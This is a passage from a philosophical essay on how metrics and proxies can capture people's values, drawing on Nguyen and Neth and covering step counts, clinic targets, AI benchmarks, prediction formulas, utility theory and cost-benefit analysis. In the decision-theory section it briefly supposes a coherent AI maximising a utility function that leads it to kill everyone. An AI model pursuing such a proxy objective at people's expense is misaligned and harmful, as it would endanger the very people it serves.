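Nguyen argues that a ready-made aim tends to fit people badly, though he doesn't claim that value capture is always wrong, and he accepts that a Fitbit can help people do what they already wanted to do. He draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who thinks people learn what to value partly by trial. They take up an aim, live with it, notice whether they feel engaged or bored, and adjust.

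Nguyen uses his own rock climbing as an example. Climbers grade each route by difficulty, and beginners usually try to climb harder grades. In an interview quoted in the forum post *Metrics*, he says trying to do this taught him to control his body and notice the beauty of small movements. After about five years he stopped improving, and the same scale began to spoil climbing for him. He switched to climbing moderate routes as elegantly as he could, and enjoyed it again.

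A climber can change her aim like this because nobody else depends on the old one. A Fitbit owner can't change what the device counts, and an applicant can't change the formula behind a law school's rank. If everyone could change these measures, people could no longer compare the results.

Feelings are a poor guide when the benefits of an activity come late or go to someone else. A patient may be bored by physiotherapy for months and still need it, and a tax inspector's dull work may do a lot of good. Nguyen's argument is therefore strongest for things like hobbies, friendships and career choices, where a person's own experience is a large part of what matters.

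Neth gives another reason why value capture is often bad, which is that maximising a proxy eventually reduces how much of the goal is achieved. The two explanations cover different cases. Someone with a modest step target may lose very little by Neth's standard, yet never find out that she would have loved dancing. The dean who despises the law school ranking isn't captured by it but still optimises hard for it, and the poor community near the school loses its legal help.

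People accept ready-made aims partly because they are pleasant to have. Players of a game know exactly what to do and how well they have done it, which is rarely true of people trying to be good parents or good philosophers. A shared metric also saves explanation, since an academic can tell a stranger that her article appeared in a top journal much more easily than she can explain why the article matters. Nguyen adds that people tend to believe things that are easy to take in, and that this makes numbers more believable. That is plausible, but the psychological findings he cites for it concern familiar statements and legible fonts, not metrics.

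### Keeping a number under control

Nguyen calls the alternative *controlled use*. Suppose he wants to be healthy, meaning that he feels good in his body, can manage complicated physical tasks and loses the stiffness that comes from too much time at a laptop. He can't consider all of that every time he decides whether to take the stairs, so he picks a step count and tries to raise it. After a few months he asks whether he is happier, moves better and feels less stiff. He keeps the step count if it has helped, adds other aims if it has helped only partly, and replaces it if it hasn't helped.

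During those months he doesn't have to keep doubting the number. In an interview for the Tanner Humanities Center's *Scoring systems, games, and value capture*, Nguyen describes an evening of cards where everyone tries to win but has come to have fun. A player who kept asking whether winning mattered would probably spoil the evening. He also says he climbs to clear his mind, which he can do only by concentrating hard on getting up the rock. Pursuing a proxy wholeheartedly for a limited time can therefore be the best way to reach the goal, as long as people stop now and then to check that the proxy still serves it.

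On an ordinary day, controlled use looks like capture, because in both cases someone is trying to take more steps. Controlled use can also turn into capture. Nguyen has heard many people say that they bought a Fitbit to become healthier or happier and realised years later that they had forgotten that aim. A vague intention to reconsider the metric some day is evidently not enough to prevent this.

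Suppose a clinic adopts a target of ten minutes per appointment in January. At the same time, it could schedule a review for July and decide what result would make it drop the target. Without a set date, a busy clinic will put the review off. For the review, two experienced doctors could judge the care described in 40 sets of case notes, half from before the target and half from after, with the dates removed. They can judge care without using the target, whereas the average appointment length would only show whether the clinic was meeting it.

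The clinic also needs the power to drop the target. If a regional authority imposed it, the doctors might find that care had become worse but be unable to drop it. Even people who have this power may not realise it. Nguyen argues in *Objectivity Laundering* that metrics look so scientific that people overlook the choices behind them. The clinic could guard against this by recording in January who chose ten minutes and why.

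W. Eric Martin, who writes about board games, objects in *Book Review* (2026) that Nguyen's *The Score* (2026) counts too many things as scoring systems. He argues that a list of countries by GDP is just a list until people treat it as a verdict, and that they can stop doing so. Controlled use of metrics depends on people having at least some of this freedom, since the same step count can be information to one person and a score to another. But the choice isn't only the individual's, because a Fitbit presents its step count as a score, and the Human Development Index came to be treated as one against its makers' advice.

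Martin also complains that the book offers no solution. Its subtitle is *How to Stop Playing Somebody Else's Game*, but near the end Nguyen writes, "It's incredibly hard, and I don't have a great answer here." Martin disliked chasing followers and could avoid most social media. But his son is in high school, and colleges will look at the boy's average grade regardless of what Martin thinks of grades.

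This is a serious limit on controlled use, but someone in the son's position can still give the number a smaller role. Nguyen imagines a student who wants to work for immigration reform and needs a well-ranked law school to gain influence. She chooses a school ranked somewhat lower than the best one that would admit her, because it offers better training in activism. How much rank she can give up depends on how much a lower rank disadvantages her, which employers and other institutions determine.

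### Reviews inside institutions

*Reliance on Metrics Is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2022) recommends that organisations use several metrics, combine them with qualitative accounts, have outsiders audit the system, and involve the people it affects.

Using several metrics helps if one measures what improving another could harm. *Stop reading engineering metrics like a balance sheet*, a newsletter for software managers, advises them never to give an engineering organisation a single metric as its objective, and to pair every key metric with a counter-metric, such as speed with quality, before each quarterly review. If faster releases cause more crashes, the crash count will rise. But if they produce code that only one person understands, that may not affect either number.

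Qualitative accounts can reveal problems that nobody thought to count, provided that someone reads them. Governments skipped the qualitative report published with the Human Development Index and went straight to the ranking. An institution can make such accounts harder to skip by presenting them before the numbers. For example, a hiring committee could read two papers by each finalist before seeing the publication counts.

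Involving those affected can go wrong if everyone involved is being assessed. Leiden Madtrics' *Insular policy feedback* describes Lithuania, where the same people design the rules for research and work under them. They adapt to policy changes almost immediately, but in ways that serve existing interests, and they often respond better to journal lists and thresholds than to the broader aim of good research. This is a reason to include people who depend on the research but don't produce it, and foreign auditors who know the field but gain nothing from the scores.

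Even a fully open process tends to produce simple numerical targets if enough people take part. In a slightly fictionalised example, Nguyen helped to plan a campaign for the humanities at his university. The participants agreed to seek 5% more academic posts and, over a longer period, a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. Nguyen would also have liked to ask for creative work and a wider range of intellectual interests. But the campaign needed targets that a changing group of representatives could present to the administration and track for years, and nobody knew how to set one for creativity.

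Nguyen calls it *value swamping* when targets like these come to dominate the thinking of the people who helped to set them. Their involvement distinguishes it from value capture and means that giving people a say doesn't prevent it. He suggests *value federalism*, by analogy with countries that make some laws nationally and others locally. Cutting carbon emissions requires millions of people to work towards the same precise target, but they gain much less from agreeing on what makes music good or exercise worthwhile.

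A number that is useful for tracking a population can be a poor guide for an individual. Public health officials can learn a lot from body mass index (BMI), which relates weight to height. A sudden five-point jump in a country's average BMI would mean that something important had happened. But Nguyen thinks BMI is a terrible way for one person to manage their health. Education is a harder case because a ministry needs to know whether children can read, but it is difficult to collect that information without teachers starting to plan their lessons around the test.

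### Replacing a beaten benchmark

AI developers compare models on *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of tasks with a score. When a system does well on one, sceptics often reply that the benchmark wasn't what they meant by intelligence. Others call this moving the goalposts, but Neth thinks it is often reasonable. A benchmark is a proxy for intelligence, and if a system can pass it without being generally intelligent, people have learned that the proxy can fail. Chess looked like a fair test because people have to think hard to play it well, but then programs beat the best players without being able to do anything else. Neth suggests treating the Turing test the same way, as a proxy for intelligence rather than a definition of it.

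A sceptic could misuse this argument by rejecting every test as soon as a machine passed it, so that no result could count against the sceptic's view. A fair critic explains what the old test left out and says in advance what result on the new one would be convincing. The critic also accepts the old result, so a system that wins at chess is still good at chess. Correcting a test can also favour the machine, because a model may be better than its score if the benchmark's answer key contains mistakes.

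A benchmark may also be fine for one use and poor for another. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* argues that existing benchmarks, which developers designed for commercial, academic or consumer uses, fail to reflect the complexities of defence. A defence ministry can therefore write its own tests without unfairly changing the standard.

Sometimes the trouble starts when developers choose a goal. In Issues in Science and Technology, Nguyen recalls asking a researcher who was building AI to make "good art" how the team had defined good art. They had used data on how long people watched Netflix. Nguyen objected that this might reward addictive art, and they replied that they would use a better large dataset if he could show them one. He doubts one will ever exist. Even without one, the team could have used the viewing data for a few months at a time, then had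 artists and critics compare the new work with the old, and stopped if the work was getting worse.

### What firm numbers do better than judgement

Without numbers, people often can't tell whether they are achieving anything. Mounk, in *C. Thi Nguyen on Why Measuring Everything Ruins Everything*, gives the example of baking bread for a neighbourhood, where it matters whether the bakers make two loaves or a hundred. Bakers who refused to count could let people starve, although they can't tell from the count whether the bread is edible.

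People outside an institution can also use numbers to hold officials to account. A patient who can't judge a hospital's medicine can check its waiting times, and a rejected applicant can check whether a published cut-off was applied to everyone. Controlled use could weaken this accountability. If managers may set a target aside whenever it stops serving the fuller goal, a badly run hospital can miss its waiting-time target and claim that it was pursuing a broader idea of care. The English four-hour target, which probably saved thousands of lives, had penalties that managers couldn't avoid with such explanations.

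Motivation raises a similar problem. Someone who reconsiders the step target every rainy evening will soon stop walking. Fixed review dates help with both problems, because nobody can abandon the target between reviews, and an institution can give the review to someone other than the managers under review. But a target that nobody can change for five years can do harm throughout that time, even though it motivates people and prevents excuses.

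The strongest evidence against relying on judgement comes from psychology. Since the 1950s, researchers have compared how well experts and fixed formulas predict outcomes, such as which patients will recover or which prisoners will reoffend. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 such studies of human health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, and the experts did substantially better in 6–16%. More experienced experts fared no better against the formulas.

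Experts did relatively worse when they had information from interviews, which suggests that more context does not always improve judgement. An interviewer learns things that no form records, but may give them too much weight.

These results are a good reason to let a formula combine the evidence when people make the same kind of prediction many times and later find out whether they were right. They are much weaker evidence about targets. The studies needed a recorded outcome to score both sides against, so they can't show whether a formula would be better at recognising original papers when nobody can agree afterwards which papers were original. Also, people can predict an outcome without changing it, but a target gives them a reason to change the formula's inputs.

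A medical example shows how a good prediction can make a bad target. *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (Thomas, 2019) describes a study of which items in patients' records best predicted a later stroke. Several of the best predictors, including accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, made no sense as risk factors. The researchers concluded that the model was picking out people who used health care a lot. Their data recorded a stroke only if the person had gone to a doctor, had the right tests and received the billing code for one.

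An insurer could still use this model to forecast its bills. But if it paid clinics to lower their patients' predicted risk, the clinics could earn the money by doing fewer colonoscopies. If patients also saw doctors less often, recorded strokes might fall too, even though just as many strokes occurred.

### Whether every coherent agent maximises something

A more abstract objection to the distinction between using a number and maximising it comes from decision theory. The theory has axioms for rational preferences, such as transitivity, which requires that someone who prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* also prefers *a* to *c*. *Representation theorems* show that anyone whose preferences satisfy all the axioms chooses as if maximising some utility function. If so, a person who keeps her use of a step count under control is also maximising something, as long as her preferences are coherent.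 The advice to use numbers without maximising them would then seem either incoherent or empty.

Suppose John and a relative of Nguyen's can each spend an evening walking alone (12,000 steps), walking with friends (8,000) or at the opera (2,000). John ranks them in that order, and she ranks them in the reverse order. Both rankings are transitive. If we give each person's favourite a utility of 3, the next 2 and the last 1, both always choose the evening with the highest utility. The theorem applies equally to both, so we can't use it to tell whether either of them is making a mistake.

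Neth replies that coherence gives very little guidance. An AI system that satisfies the axioms maximises some utility function, but this could be one that leads it to kill everyone. Requiring the system to learn people's preferences does not help either, because the theorems imply that learning someone's preferences amounts to learning their utility function, which is no easier than building a good proxy in the first place.

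The distinction between using a number and maximising it is also compatible with the theorem. The relative's utility function summarises preferences she already has. She couldn't write it down, and she doesn't consult it when she books the opera. John checks his step count and follows it when it conflicts with dinner. Controlled use depends on whether someone can override the number they are following because of something it leaves out, and the theorem doesn't address that.

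Changing a proxy after a review needn't be incoherent either. If the relative takes up step counting and learns that it hurts her knees, she can drop it for that reason without changing how she ranks outcomes. Nguyen's change of heart about climbing is a harder case because his values seem to have changed. The usual axioms concern preferences at one time, so this change doesn't violate them, but we can't use them to show that his new values are better than his old ones.

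Neth concludes that anyone applying decision theory faces a dilemma. A *broad* utility function covers everything that matters, but nobody can write it down and use it. A *narrow* one, such as the amount of money made, is usable, but maximising it will eventually damage whatever it omits. The claim about damage holds only in the long run and under Neth's conditions about omitted features, so it doesn't rule out using a narrow function for a while and then revising it.

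### Cost-benefit analysis and effective altruism

Neth applies the dilemma to cost-benefit analysis and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to help others. Neth considers the metrics used in both to be proxies and argues that decision procedures of this kind are often self-defeating in the long run. This argument is compatible with the view that only outcomes matter, since someone who holds that view could refuse to maximise a formula because doing so leads to worse outcomes.

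Nguyen's example of a new overpass shows how a cost-benefit analysis can go wrong. Planners can estimate fairly easily how much time drivers will save and how many businesses will move in, but the noise, the loss of beauty and the effect of dividing two neighbourhoods are much harder to quantify. Suppose a city is considering two designs, with values in millions of pounds.

| Option | Measured net benefit | Unmeasured harm | True value |
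|---|---|---|---|
| Wide overpass | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Narrow overpass | 22 | 5 | 17 |
| No overpass | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The analysis favours the wide overpass. When unmeasured harm is included, that option is 12 million worse than the narrow one but still better than building nothing. If its unmeasured harm were 40 million instead of 25 million, building it would leave the city 10 million worse off.

Nobody at the city can fill in the last two columns, but the first is still useful. Counting only what the planners could measure, the wide overpass is worth 8 million more than the narrow one. The council can therefore ask residents whether sparing them the extra noise and the larger wall is worth more than 8 million. That question is much easier to answer than what a neighbourhood is worth, and it lets the council use the figures while still making the decision itself.

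Neth's claim that these procedures are often self-defeating is stronger than the model supports, because a council choosing between two designs isn't seeking the highest possible value of a proxy. The danger is greater when a national agency ranks thousands of projects and engineers, knowing the formula, design their proposals to score well.

The same is true of charity. A donor who compares a few charities by their cost per life saved puts little pressure on that metric and may do far more good than one who gives to whoever asks first. A movement that used the metric to direct all of its money and its members' careers would be more likely to neglect what it omits. Effective altruists aim to do the most good, not to maximise any particular metric, so they can change the metric without giving up their aim. For example, a foundation could choose grants by cost per life saved for three years,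 then send people who hadn't helped choose them to ask the recipients what had changed.
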